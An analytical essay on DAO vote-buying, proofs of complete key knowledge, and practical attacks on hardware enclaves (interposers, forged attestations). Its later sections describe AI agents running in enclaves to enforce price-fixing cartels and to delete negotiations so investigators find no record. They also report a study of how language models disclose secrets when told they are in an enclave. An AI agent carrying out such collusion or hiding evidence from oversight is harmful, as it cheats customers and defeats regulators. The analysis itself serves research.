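1. The prover sends a Schnorr commitment, a.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random value v and starts a clock. The prover could not have started on the puzzle earlier, because it depends on v.
3. The prover prepares a block of data B in two parts. Hashing the first part with v gives the challenge, c = H(B₁ ‖ v), and the second part contains the matching response, s.
4. The mining chip tries up to β different numbers x, looking for one that satisfies H(B ‖ x) < 2^ℓ/d. Here ℓ is the length of the hash in bits, so each try succeeds with probability 1/d.
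5. If no number works, the prover prepares another block with a new challenge and response but the same a.
6. She sends the verifier a winning block and number before time runs out.

The limit β is so low that one block will rarely contain a solution. The prover therefore has to send the chip several blocks, and any two of them reveal the key by the subtraction shown above. The verifier receives only the block that contains the solution, so he learns nothing about the key. The prover can't gain extra tries by changing the response, because each challenge has only one valid response.

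Kelkar and colleagues tested this with an Antminer S9, an outdated Bitcoin miner that cost them about $100 and computes 13 trillion hashes a second. They assumed an enclave on a fast processor computes about 67 million hashes a second. They allowed 12 seconds per round, Ethereum's interval between blocks, and set β = 2⁴⁰ and d = 7 × 10¹³. The prover must solve at least 7 of 12 puzzles, with at most 144 seconds of puzzle time.

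The table applies their formulas to four kinds of prover. The 60,000-processor case is an addition to the ones they analysed.

| Prover | Chance of solving one puzzle | Chance of solving at least 7 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest voter with the old miner | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| Cheat who sends a miner only one block per round | 1.6% | Less than one in a billion |
| Cheat with 10,000 processors running enclaves | 11% | Below 0.01% |
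| Cheat with 60,000 processors running enclaves | 50% | About 38% |

The miner is almost 200,000 times as fast as one enclave, but the safety margin is much smaller because separate enclaves can work on the same puzzle at once. Six times as many processors would make an otherwise hopeless attack worth trying. The same processors could also serve one seller after another, since each proof takes less than three minutes. A newer miner widens the margin. Kelkar and colleagues calculate that with a 2022 model, which computes 154 trillion hashes a second, eight rounds of five seconds bring both kinds of error below one in a million, again against 10,000 processors.

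The estimates cover only enclaves on ordinary processors. NVIDIA's newer graphics processors also support enclaves, and graphics processors generally compute hashes much faster. A cheat using them would probably need far fewer than 10,000 chips, so anyone setting the difficulty in 2026 should first measure how fast they compute hashes.

A cheater could also spread the blocks across miners with different owners, so that no owner sees two. Kelkar and colleagues consider this impractical, because any two owners who shared their blocks with each other could recover the key.

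### What the prototype costs

In the prototype, a smart contract on Ethereum checks the proofs. The fees below are based on the October 2023 price of about $1.55 per 100,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computational work.

| Operation | Gas | Approximate fee |
|---|---|---|
| Register the key and commitments | 366,485 | $5.68 |
| Start a challenge | 70,209 | $1.09 |
| Check the proof | 7,620,401 | $118.12 |
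| Record the result | 54,260 | $0.84 |

Performing each operation once costs about $126, not counting the miner. Selling a vote for the first time through the 2023 Dark DAO cost about a third of a cent on Sapphire, so on a public blockchain the defence is much more expensive than the attack. Most of the $126 pays for Ethereum to check the proof. A voting website could check it on its own server for almost nothing, but voters would have to trust the site to do so honestly.

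A voter needs only one proof per key, because once she has seen the key she could have kept a copy, and nothing later can prove that she didn't. The prototype therefore includes a permanent registry that other applications can consult cheaply. The registry's managers can remove a method of proof that turns out to be insecure.

The registry is also useful outside voting. Kelkar and colleagues used it to issue digital collectibles that only addresses with proven free keys can hold, which prevents people from secretly sharing ownership. They also propose key-coupling, a joint proof for two keys, which shows that one person controls both addresses in a transfer. This can exempt the transfer from an artist's royalty, or the new address from another identity check. With an ordinary proof of knowledge, two strangers could pretend to be one person by running a joint computation.

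### The phone version

Few voters own a Bitcoin miner, but most new phones contain an enclave. In the Android version, a voter exports the private key from her wallet and types it into an app. The app signs a fixed message with the key and asks the phone's enclave for a certificate that contains the signature. She sends the certificate to a smart contract, which checks that the phone started an approved operating system, that the request came from the right app, and that the signature matches her address.

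This is weaker evidence than a direct attestation from an enclave. The phone attests to its operating system and the app's identity, but the app runs outside the secure hardware. Kelkar and colleagues mention reports that one phone model, the ASUS ROG 3, passed the strongest hardware check even when its operating system was not protected. They limit the number of proofs per device because a compromised phone could certify many encumbered keys as free.

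The fee is about 1.5 million gas for each certificate in a chain that runs from the phone to Google. At the 2023 price, a chain of four would cost about $93. Publishing the chain also lets the phone's manufacturer link the device to the voter's Ethereum address. To prevent this, a separate enclave could check the certificates privately, or the voter could submit a zero-knowledge proof about the hidden part.

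Kelkar and colleagues recommend the phone version as an extra layer of defence, or for uses where a failure would do little harm. Those uses don't include a vote on a large treasury.

### An attack on the mining puzzle

The security proof for the mining scheme treats the hash function as a black box that must receive its whole input at once. Real hash functions process a long input in pieces, carrying an intermediate result from one piece to the next. *On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge* (Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) presents practical attacks on the scheme that exploit this difference. Bitcoin's hashing also lets miners do part of the work in advance.

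A cheat could presumably have an enclave process the piece that contains the Schnorr response and pass only the intermediate result to the miner. The miner would still do most of the hashing and the verifier would accept the proof, but Alice could no longer read the responses and calculate her key from them.

Ciszewski and colleagues propose modified schemes that avoid the faulty assumption, but leave the formal security analysis to a full version of the paper. In the meantime, a DAO should not rely on proofs from the original mining scheme. The enclave and phone versions don't use the puzzle, so this attack doesn't affect them.

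### Individual cryptography

Stefan Dziembowski, Sebastian Faust and Tomasz Lizurej developed a similar idea, individual cryptography, presented at CRYPTO 2023. It aims to ensure that one person holds a secret in full, and it also requires so many hashes that enclaves and committees cannot compute them fast enough. IDEAS NCBR (2023), the Polish institute where two of them worked, described it as a way to stop people from sharing subscriptions to services such as Netflix. If an outsider can log in only by learning the subscriber's secret, the subscriber risks losing money by sharing access.

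Kelkar and colleagues, who developed a rival approach, say the 2023 work mostly covers a simpler case in which the verifier also knows the secret. That difference matters for voting because a DAO must not learn a voter's private key, whereas a streaming service may know its customer's password. They also say that the 2023 model, which separates fast hashing from slow, cannot describe their enclave construction. The two approaches share a practical weakness. IDEAS NCBR acknowledged that an ordinary user would need a tool such as a Bitcoin miner.

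### SPoCK and sequential hashing

The puzzle needs so many hashes because a cheat can divide them among many machines. D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak (2026), in *SPoCK*, make the prover compute the hashes in sequence, each depending on earlier results, so that extra machines help much less. They embed the puzzle from Kelkar and colleagues in a proof of sequential work, an existing way to show that someone has done a long chain of calculations. This gives meaningful security with far fewer hashes and might let honest voters use standard hardware.

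The gain is greatest against a committee that holds the key in shares, because its members have to exchange messages while computing each hash. Suppose these exchanges take only a thousandth of a second per hash. A million hashes in sequence would then take the committee almost 17 minutes, and adding members wouldn't shorten that. A computer that does ten million hashes a second would finish in a tenth of a second.

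An enclave is harder to slow down, because it computes hashes inside an ordinary processor without exchanging messages. Kelkar and colleagues had noted another difficulty with sequential puzzles: an enclave might compute the sensitive early values and leave the rest to faster hardware outside. D'Antona and colleagues offer a variant that needs a lot of memory throughout the calculation and is more secure against enclaves.

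How much better probably depends on the enclave. A large memory requirement is a serious obstacle for an enclave with little protected memory. But current server processors can protect the memory of a whole virtual machine, so a briber who rents such a machine might run the calculation almost as fast as an honest voter. Because SPoCK also builds on the puzzle that Ciszewski and colleagues attacked, its users need to check that a prover cannot process the sensitive pieces in advance.

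### Selling the whole key

Proof of complete knowledge stops a seller from offering exclusive use of her key, but she can still give the buyer a copy. Kelkar and colleagues expect the risk of losing the money the key controls to discourage her. Snapshot weakens this deterrent because it usually counts the tokens each address held when the proposal was created. After that, she can move her tokens to another address and hand over the old key, which can still cast the vote but no longer controls her money.

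The buyer knows that the voter may have kept a copy of the key too. Under re-voting or MACI, he can't be sure that his ballot will count, so the proof still makes the key less valuable to him.

A company that runs mining hardware could create another loophole by completing the proof for Alice's encumbered key. The company would learn the key in the process, without Alice learning it. The briber would have to trust the company not to give her the key, and Alice would have to trust it not to steal her tokens. Bribers and sellers use enclaves to avoid depending on such a middleman, but both might trust a well-known company enough to use it.

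### Honest voters who cannot pass

Some honest voters fail the test because they have no single key to expose. To prevent theft, they may use an arrangement in which no one person has full control. For example, a company may keep its tokens in a smart contract that requires approval from three of its five directors, or a custody firm may split the key among several computers.

A DAO could exempt accounts that a smart contract controls, but a briber could then put the restrictions in a contract. The DAO could instead inspect each contract's code and require proofs from the people who hold its keys. Some contracts let the owner replace those keys, so an old proof may not show who controls the account now.

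Hardware wallets pose a different problem. They protect a key by never releasing it, so the owner would have to enter her backup into a computer or phone to complete the proof. Kelkar and colleagues warn that malicious software could trick inexperienced users into revealing their keys this way. This fraud would be easier if users were routinely asked to type in their private keys.

The burden matters most where turnout is already low. A person with $50 in tokens won't pay $126 to vote, while a large holder will hardly notice the expense. If the requirement drives away small holders, the DAO becomes harder to corrupt through thousands of small bribes but easier to control with a few large holdings. A DAO could reduce this effect by paying for the proofs or checking them on its own server.

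### AI agents with restricted keys

The research on complete knowledge concerns people's keys, so any conclusions about AI agents are inferences. Suppose a company gives an agent a wallet with $10,000 in tokens. To limit the damage from mistakes, the company keeps the key in an enclave that blocks any transfer over $100 without a person's approval but lets the agent cast any ballot. Another company's agent uses an enclave that signs only the ballots a briber has chosen.

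If a DAO requires proof of complete knowledge, both agents fail because their enclaves never release the keys, so the DAO cannot tell a key locked as a safeguard from one locked for a bribe. The agent with the spending limit could pass if the company released its key, but then anyone who manipulated the agent could empty the wallet.

The company could also keep a readable copy of the key and complete the proof itself. This would show that the company can vote freely, which may be enough if the DAO regards the company as the voter. The agent would still have to request signatures from the enclave, but the spending limit would no longer stop a dishonest employee or thief with access to the copy.

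For a more precise test, the DAO could ask the enclave to attest to its policy and check that the policy allows every possible ballot. The agent with the spending limit would pass and the bribed one would fail. But the DAO would also need to know that nobody can change the policy before the vote, and that no other program controls the login key the agent uses to request signatures. Somebody, most naturally the person or company the agent acts for, would eventually have to prove complete knowledge of a key.

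Alternatively, the company could keep the tokens under a restricted key and delegate their votes to an unrestricted one. The voting key would pass the test without putting the tokens at risk. But that key would control no money, so its holder could sell a copy with little to lose. A DAO could restore some of the deterrent by requiring a deposit that anyone with the voting key can take, as MACI does.

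## Judging how far the hardware can be trusted

A voter who uses an enclave to prove that her key is unencumbered relies on the same chips as a briber. Both need a processor that keeps secrets and signs only true reports, and researchers have repeatedly broken both guarantees. How much these failures protect a vote depends mostly on who has access to the machine.

### What a broken enclave costs each party

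An attacker who can read an enclave's memory can copy an encumbered key, and the seller may lose every token the key controls. A seller who can read her own enclave's memory can recover her key, take the bribe and still vote as she likes.

An attacker who can forge attestations has other ways to cheat. A seller can pass off an ordinary key as encumbered, and the briber then pays for a vote he never gets. The briber can protect himself in a public vote by paying only after voting closes, but in a secret ballot he may have only the attestation to rely on. A briber who hosts the sellers' wallets can run a program that copies their keys, with a forged attestation that it is the honest wallet they inspected.

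Breaking into one enclave can also expose the members of a scheme across a whole network. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked Secret, a secret-contract network whose validators all keep the same master key in their enclaves. They broke into the enclave on one machine and obtained the master key, which let them read the private data of every contract. Other networks, including Sapphire, may manage their keys differently. But if outsiders have copied a network's encrypted records, a key that leaks years later could still reveal who sold their votes.

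### From side channels to memory boards

The early attacks used side channels, which are indirect clues to a secret, such as the time a calculation takes. Schlegel and Sun cite a 2018 attack on speculative execution, in which a processor does work in advance that it may later discard. *SGAxe* describes a later attack of this kind that extracted the key SGX used to sign attestations, so that fake enclaves could pass as genuine. Newer designs were also vulnerable. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP, and two attacks on Intel's TDX in 2024. Chip makers could usually address such flaws with updates.

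In 2025, researchers published three attacks that updates cannot fully fix. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacks exploit the weaker memory protection in server chips. Intel's older SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 MB, according to Chuang and colleagues. To protect up to a terabyte, the server version uses weaker encryption, which always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same result. The processor also can't check whether the data it reads back is current.

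The Battering RAM and WireTap attacks work on DDR4, the older type of server memory. The Hacker News (2025) put the equipment cost at under $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap. WireTap extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek, and used forged attestations to decrypt contract data on two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret.

TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated the cost at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel rated as fully up to date. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check with a report from another computer while running the workload without any protection. On AMD's newest chips, they extracted the type of signing key that Ethereum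 accounts use and that a thief would want from an encumbered wallet.

### What 2026 has added

Several attacks published in 2026 require only control of the host's software, not physical access. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes one that can recover a private key from a single faulty signature. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes another that gives a malicious host access to protected memory and lets it forge attestations. AMD released updates for both.

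The third attack affects EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) extracted the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret could forge a report for any firmware version, so the remote party can no longer verify that a machine has recent security fixes. AMD's specialist thought no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. A careful briber would have to refuse every machine of that generation.

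*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer that makes DDR5 memory silently ignore new data. Its parts cost $159, and an attacker can install it in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack through software. With it, the owner of a machine that uses Intel's TDX can run a program of her choice and have the chip attest that she is running a different, trusted one. The effect on AMD's chips is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

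| Attack | Products | What the attacker needs | Vendors' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access and control of the host; under $50 | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Physical access and control of the host; about $1,000 | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host; under $1,000 | Out of scope |
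| StackWarp (2026) | SEV-SNP | Control of the host | Updates |
| Fabricked (2026) | SEV-SNP | Control of the host | Updates |
| Root secret extraction (2026) | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Control of the host | No action necessary |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the host; $159 | Out of scope |

"Out of scope" means the makers never promised to stop an attacker who can reach the hardware. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no plans for a fix. Intel pointed out that a stronger integrity mode on some of its processors helps against Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could forge the attestation of their own machine even in that mode. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the encryption in existing chips. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026)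 considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic.

### Why it matters who hosts the enclave

Every attack in the table requires control of the host or physical access to the machine, so an internet connection alone is not enough. A company that rents an enclave from a large cloud provider may reasonably accept this risk. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the security model assumes the provider will not physically tamper with running machines.

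That trust makes little sense when one party to a corrupt deal owns the machine. In the 2018 cartel design, each seller runs the wallet at home, with physical access to the machine, full control of its software and possibly a motive to cheat. In the 2023 prototype, the keys are held on Sapphire's machines, so a seller could cheat this way only by running one of them or recruiting someone who does. That is harder, but Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is.

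One successful attack can also help people who could not carry it out themselves. An attacker with a stolen Intel attestation key can sign false reports on any processor, and the test equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains that a verifier can't tell them from genuine ones. The attacker could therefore sell forged attestations to vote sellers.

A genuine attestation doesn't show where the machine is either. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and that none stopped an attacker from diverting the data to another machine.

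The parties could respond by accepting only machines in trusted data centres. AMD lets registered cloud providers use attestation keys that identify them, and Intel lets owners vouch for their machines. Sakurai proposes a version that works across chip makers. An organization signs a certificate for each chip's unique identifier, and the remote party checks that the identifier in the attestation matches. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are already adopting location checks or lists of approved processors.

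A briber could use such certificates to protect the parties from each other without telling the cloud provider what he is running. But the provider would know which customer rented the machine, could shut it down, and might have to hand over records.

### What the chip maker can block

Chip makers have some power over who can use attestation. They can refuse a licence, as Daian and co-authors expected Intel to do. They can also revoke a compromised chip's certificate or decline to issue a new one. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) contrasts Intel's reliance on a central certificate authority with AMD's use of a key inside each chip's security processor. However, AMD's chips also depend on certificates from AMD.

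These powers are poorly suited to stopping a particular collusion program. A certificate authenticates a chip and its firmware, and the maker can issue it without learning what program the owner will run. If the maker also operates the service that checks reports, it could reject the digest of a known vote-buying program, but the briber could then change one line of the program to get a new digest. On a network such as Sapphire, the chips attest to the platform that runs everyone's contracts, so blocking a Dark DAO this way would block the whole network, including its lawful users.

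A maker also has commercial reasons not to interfere, since it sells enclaves on the promise that outsiders cannot control what runs inside them. A court order or public scandal might lead it to interfere, but somebody would first have to identify the machines. Revocation can also be slow. Sakurai notes that someone must report a compromised machine to the maker, which may then take time to act.

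The maker's greater power is its control of the root of the certificate chain, which it could use to certify a false enclave as genuine. Daian and co-authors acknowledged that a seller's money was safe only if Intel did not collude with the vote buyer. A government with authority over the maker might be able to order a false certificate, which would let an investigator's machine join a cartel's network and read its membership list. This is an inference from how attestation works, and the cartel's members would have no technical way to rule it out.

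### Do hardware flaws make the threat negligible?

People may not trust a corrupt deal if the other party can fake an attestation with $159 in parts. This is a serious problem for the 2018 design, especially in a secret ballot with large bribes. However, the $159 doesn't include a suitable server, and using the board takes skill. At $5 a vote, a cheat would have to sell 32 votes just to pay for the parts.

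Many sellers also have little reason to cheat, because an apathetic voter doesn't care which side wins and gets the same bribe whether or not she keeps control of her key. The greater risk to the briber comes from opponents who want to take his money and vote against him, or sellers who want to sell the same vote twice.

He can also allow for some cheating in his budget. If he pays b per vote and a fraction q of the sellers cheat, each vote he actually gets costs him

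b / (1 − q)

If the bribe b is $5 and the share q of bribed voters who cheat is 10%, each vote delivered costs the briber about $5.56. Each cheater who votes for the other side also cancels one of the votes the briber bought, so the loss is larger in a close contest. Even then, imperfect hardware makes a cheap bribe more expensive but may not make it unprofitable.

The seller's risk grows with her holdings. If there is a 1% chance that someone steals the key while her tokens are in the wallet, she should want about 50 cents extra to risk $50, but $10,000 to risk $1 million. Hardware flaws therefore deter large holders much more than small ones. Under Snapshot's usual counting rule, a seller can reduce the risk by moving her tokens out as soon as the proposal appears.

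Lawful users have also kept using enclaves after serious breaks. Phala responded to WireTap by moving from SGX to newer enclaves, and said its dstack software was unaffected because it didn't use SGX. Chuang and colleagues then broke dstack's protection on TDX. Phala's choice is weak evidence of how criminals would behave, but it shows that demand can continue after a published attack.

### Spreading the risk over several machines

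Daian and co-authors and Kelkar and colleagues suggest networks of enclaves or multiparty computation as alternatives to a single chip. Whether a network is safer than one enclave depends on how it stores the key. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of three machines:

| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker gets the key |
|---|---|
| One machine holds the key | 10% |
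| All three hold a full copy | 27.1% |
| Each holds a share, and any two shares are enough | 2.8% |
| Each holds a share, and all three are necessary | 0.1% |

Copying the key keeps the scheme running if a machine fails, but gives the attacker more places to steal it. Splitting the key makes theft harder, but if all three shares are needed, one failed machine stops the scheme. The figures are also optimistic, because breaks are rarely independent. DDRop affects both Intel and AMD, so using chips from both makers would not rule out a shared weakness. Spreading the machines among owners who are unlikely to cooperate probably helps more.

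### The damage to defences

The sceptic's argument also applies to defences that use enclaves, such as the voting scheme that Miers and colleagues outlined and the simpler proof of complete knowledge. Forged attestations would defeat both, and the voters' keys could still be encumbered.

These defences may be harder to protect than the bribery scheme. A briber can require enclaves in a guarded data centre. A proof of complete knowledge is difficult to run there, because the voter must be able to read the key as it enters the checking program. If she sent the key to a remote server over an encrypted connection, another enclave could encrypt it and hide it from her. The check therefore has to run on hardware she can physically reach, where a vote seller can most easily tamper with it.

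## Agreements AI agents could enforce through enclaves

In the schemes described so far, people stay outside the enclave and leave a key inside it. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to act for a person or company, called its principal. Because the agent is software, it can run inside the enclave with the key. The other side of a deal can check which program the agent is running, and that program can make the deal impossible to break. Two competing companies could use this to enforce a joint venture agreement or a price-fixing agreement.

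### Programs that read each other

Economists use the prisoner's dilemma to study promises that nobody can enforce. Suppose two firms deal with each other once, and each can cooperate or defect. They earn $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns $5 and the other earns nothing. Each firm earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and earn $1 each.

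In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both firms submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both firms cooperate and each earns $3. If one firm submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first firm earns at most $1. Neither firm can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The firms can cooperate without relying on a court, reputation or future dealings.

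Tennenholtz extends the result to any number of players. Programs like this can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could get if all the others tried to hurt her. Both price-fixing cartels and peace treaties can meet that condition.

The theory assumes that the program a player shows is the one that acts for her. An enclave can assure strangers of this through attestation, and they can compare two attested digests instead of two program texts. But one extra blank space changes the digest, so two programs meant to cooperate would defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considers the exact-copy solution fragile for this kind of reason.

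A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can each find this proof, despite the apparent circularity, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that no procedure can determine how every possible program will behave. They instead have a language model read the opponent's code and write a program in response. This worked in several simple coordination games and a grid-world foraging task, though a model can misread code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had already tested language models in games where the players see each other's code.

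Firms that can talk beforehand don't need such sophistication, because they can agree on one program and check its digest, but they do have to agree. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that ordinary equilibria survive when players submit programs, so two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

### How enforcement changes a cartel

A cartel faces a similar dilemma in every period, and its members usually keep to the agreement because they fear a price war. Suppose n equal sellers fix a price and share a total profit of Π per period. A seller who slightly undercuts the others takes all of Π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost forever, so nobody makes a profit again.

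Let δ be the weight a seller puts on next period's profit compared with this period's. Staying in the cartel is worth

Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … = Π / (n(1 − δ))

and cheating is worth Π. The cartel therefore holds only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The table shows what happens when the sellers share $100,000 per period and δ is 0.8.

| Sellers | Smallest δ that sustains the cartel | Value of staying | Value of cheating |
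|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | 0.8 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 | 0.9 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

If each seller's bidding key sits in an enclave whose program will not sign a bid below the cartel price, no seller can undercut the others, and the limit on δ no longer applies. Ten sellers who will never meet again could then fix the price of a single contract.

An enclave adds more when the sellers compete less often. If they change prices every day and see each other's prices at once, δ is close to 1, and even ten of them may not need an enclave. But if they compete for a large contract that comes up every five years, and each values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, δ is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. That is enough for two sellers to collude without an enclave, but three would need 0.67. An enclave also helps where a seller could hide a discount from the rest of the cartel.

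The program must control every route to a sale. Otherwise, a seller could cheat by bidding through a second company or promising the customer a rebate later. In this simple model, a seller outside the cartel could also undercut it by a cent and take the whole market. The program could discourage sellers from staying out by binding nobody until all ten have joined, since a seller who refused would then face ordinary competition. It could not stop a new company from entering the market the following year.

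### Attested code and model behaviour

An enclave can attest to a language model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its output. This proves which model is running but not how it will behave. Lin and colleagues describe neural networks as incomprehensible to other agents because their behaviour is spread over millions of parameters. A person can read a short program and confirm that it never signs a bid below $100. If a language model is given the same rule as an instruction, it may misinterpret the rule or make an exception in response to a persuasive message from a customer.

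The parties can avoid this problem by giving the key to a small program and letting the model only propose bids. If the program is written to reject bids under $100, it won't sign one for $80 even if the model proposes it. The other party then needs to trust the program and the enclave, but not the model. An agent's promise is enforceable only if a simple program controls the final action.

A program running in an enclave can enforce a price, a deadline or a payment because it can check them, but it cannot check whether an agent bargained in good faith or described a product honestly. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) similarly point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a commitment can be perfectly credible and still act on false information that someone gave it.

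Cryptographic proofs could also show that a particular model produced an output, without relying on a chip maker. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that these proofs worked for models the size of GPT-2, an early, very small language model, but with an overhead of 10 to 20 times the usual running time. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, enclaves slowed a well-configured model far less, so they are more practical for large models.

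### Credible forgetting

People cannot erase a memory on demand or convince others that they have. Schlegel and Sun study agents that can credibly forget, because an enclave can attest that an agent runs a program that always deletes certain information.

In one of their examples, a shop meets the same customer on two days. The most he would pay for an item is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1. If the shop remembers him, it will charge more on the second day after a sale on the first. He expects this, so he hesitates to buy. In equilibrium, the shop charges 30 cents on the first day and he buys only if the item is worth at least 60 cents to him. If he buys, the price doubles the next day, and otherwise it stays at 30 cents. The shop's expected revenue is

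0.4 × ($0.30 + $0.60) + 0.3 × $0.30 = $0.45

A shop that forgets its customers charges 50 cents on both days and earns 0.5 × ($0.50 + $0.50) = $0.50. (The printed calculation in *Conditional Recall* swaps two of the probabilities, but its total is correct.)

Schlegel and Sun present forgetting mainly as a way to make bargaining more efficient, but in this example the customer loses more than the shop gains. Under the same assumptions, his expected benefit falls from 32.5 cents to 25 cents.

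Forgetting can also defeat a threat. In another example, a gang extorts money from a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, so that later victims will pay more. If all the owners forget the gang's history, and the gang knows it, violence no longer builds a useful reputation, so the gang accepts small payments. If only one owner forgets, that owner gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others.

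Forgetting could also weaken an ordinary cartel, because its members can't punish cheating they don't remember. But a cartel whose program blocks low bids doesn't need to punish anyone, so its agents could delete their discussions without losing control over prices.

### NDAI agreements

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, but a buyer who has heard the description may no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) help, but enforcing them takes evidence and a lawsuit.

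*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inventor and a buyer each send an AI agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the buyer's agent evaluates it and makes an offer. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, it deletes the session.

Suppose an invention is worth ω with the buyer's investment, and the inventor could earn a fraction α₀ of that alone. If the agents divide the gain from cooperating equally, the price is

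P = ω × (1 + α₀) / 2

If an invention is worth $1 million with investment and $400,000 without it, the price is $700,000. Each side is then $300,000 better off than if the inventor had kept the idea secret.

Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that make mistakes. The buyer gives his agent a maximum budget, and the inventor's agent rejects offers below a minimum. In one example, the buyer's expected profit falls to zero when payment errors reach 0.4 (on a scale where the best invention is worth 1), but with a budget cap it doesn't fall to zero until errors reach 0.6. The cap is a simple program that controls the final payment, so it works even if the model's judgement is poor.

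They deal with imperfect hardware by splitting the secret among several enclave providers. Suppose that k providers would have to collude to read it, each has a chance p of being caught, and the penalty is C. The secret is safe if its value is no more than

Φ = k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

If each provider has a 50% chance of being caught and faces a $1 million penalty, one provider can safely hold a secret worth $1 million, while three can protect one worth $21 million. The estimate assumes that the chances of detection are independent and that someone will impose the penalty. Neither assumption is certain if an attacker can exploit the same hardware flaw on all three machines, or if a machine's owner breaks into it unnoticed.

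### What a cartel could do with deleted negotiations

Stephenson and colleagues study honest trade, and neither their paper nor *Conditional Recall* discusses cartels, so the following example is an inference. Three firms could carry out a contract at costs of $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, and the customer is willing to pay up to $100,000. In open competition, the firm with the lowest cost wins by bidding just under $70,000 and earns a profit of about $10,000.

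If the firms wanted to collude, comparing their costs would help, but each might fear that its rivals would use the figures against it if the cartel collapsed. Their agents could compare costs in an enclave instead. The program would pick the firm with the lowest costs to win the contract at $100,000, have the others bid higher, divide the $40,000 profit and delete the discussion, so investigators would find no transcript. The customer would pay about $30,000 more.

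Some information would survive the deletion. The firm with costs of $70,000 would learn that at least one rival was cheaper. The bids and any side payments would still exist, and each firm would know what it had told its own agent. The program also could not detect whether a firm had lied about its costs to get a larger share.

The paradox also protects people from some thefts, because a thief has trouble proving that stolen information is genuine without giving it away. Schlegel and Sun give the example of a spy who wants to sell a list of American agents to the KGB. An NDAI agreement would let the buyer inspect the list before paying, so an enclave that helps inventors could also help people sell stolen secrets.

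### Whether current agents take advantage of enclaves

A language model can detect whether it is running in an enclave only through what appears in its input. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how this affects an agent negotiating the sale of an invention. They ran ten models through ten invention cases under four conditions, five times each, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much the seller's agent disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

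| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but an attestation check failed | 0.091 |

The unsupported claim made agents noticeably more open, even though anyone could have written it. A successful check added little on average, but its effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. All ten models disclosed less when the check failed.

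None of the agents ran in an enclave, and the check was a tool that simply returned true or false. The experiment therefore measured how models react to evidence about security, not whether they can verify that evidence. Bottazzi and Park acknowledge that disclosure is an imperfect measure of trust. The models were current in early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

Bottazzi and Park had expected NDAI agreements to help language models form alliances in Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. The models instead exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances. Evidently, giving agents a private place to collude doesn't make them good at it. But their lack of skill offers limited protection, because a principal who wants them to collude can have ordinary software check the attestation and enforce the terms.

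### Bidders who commit first

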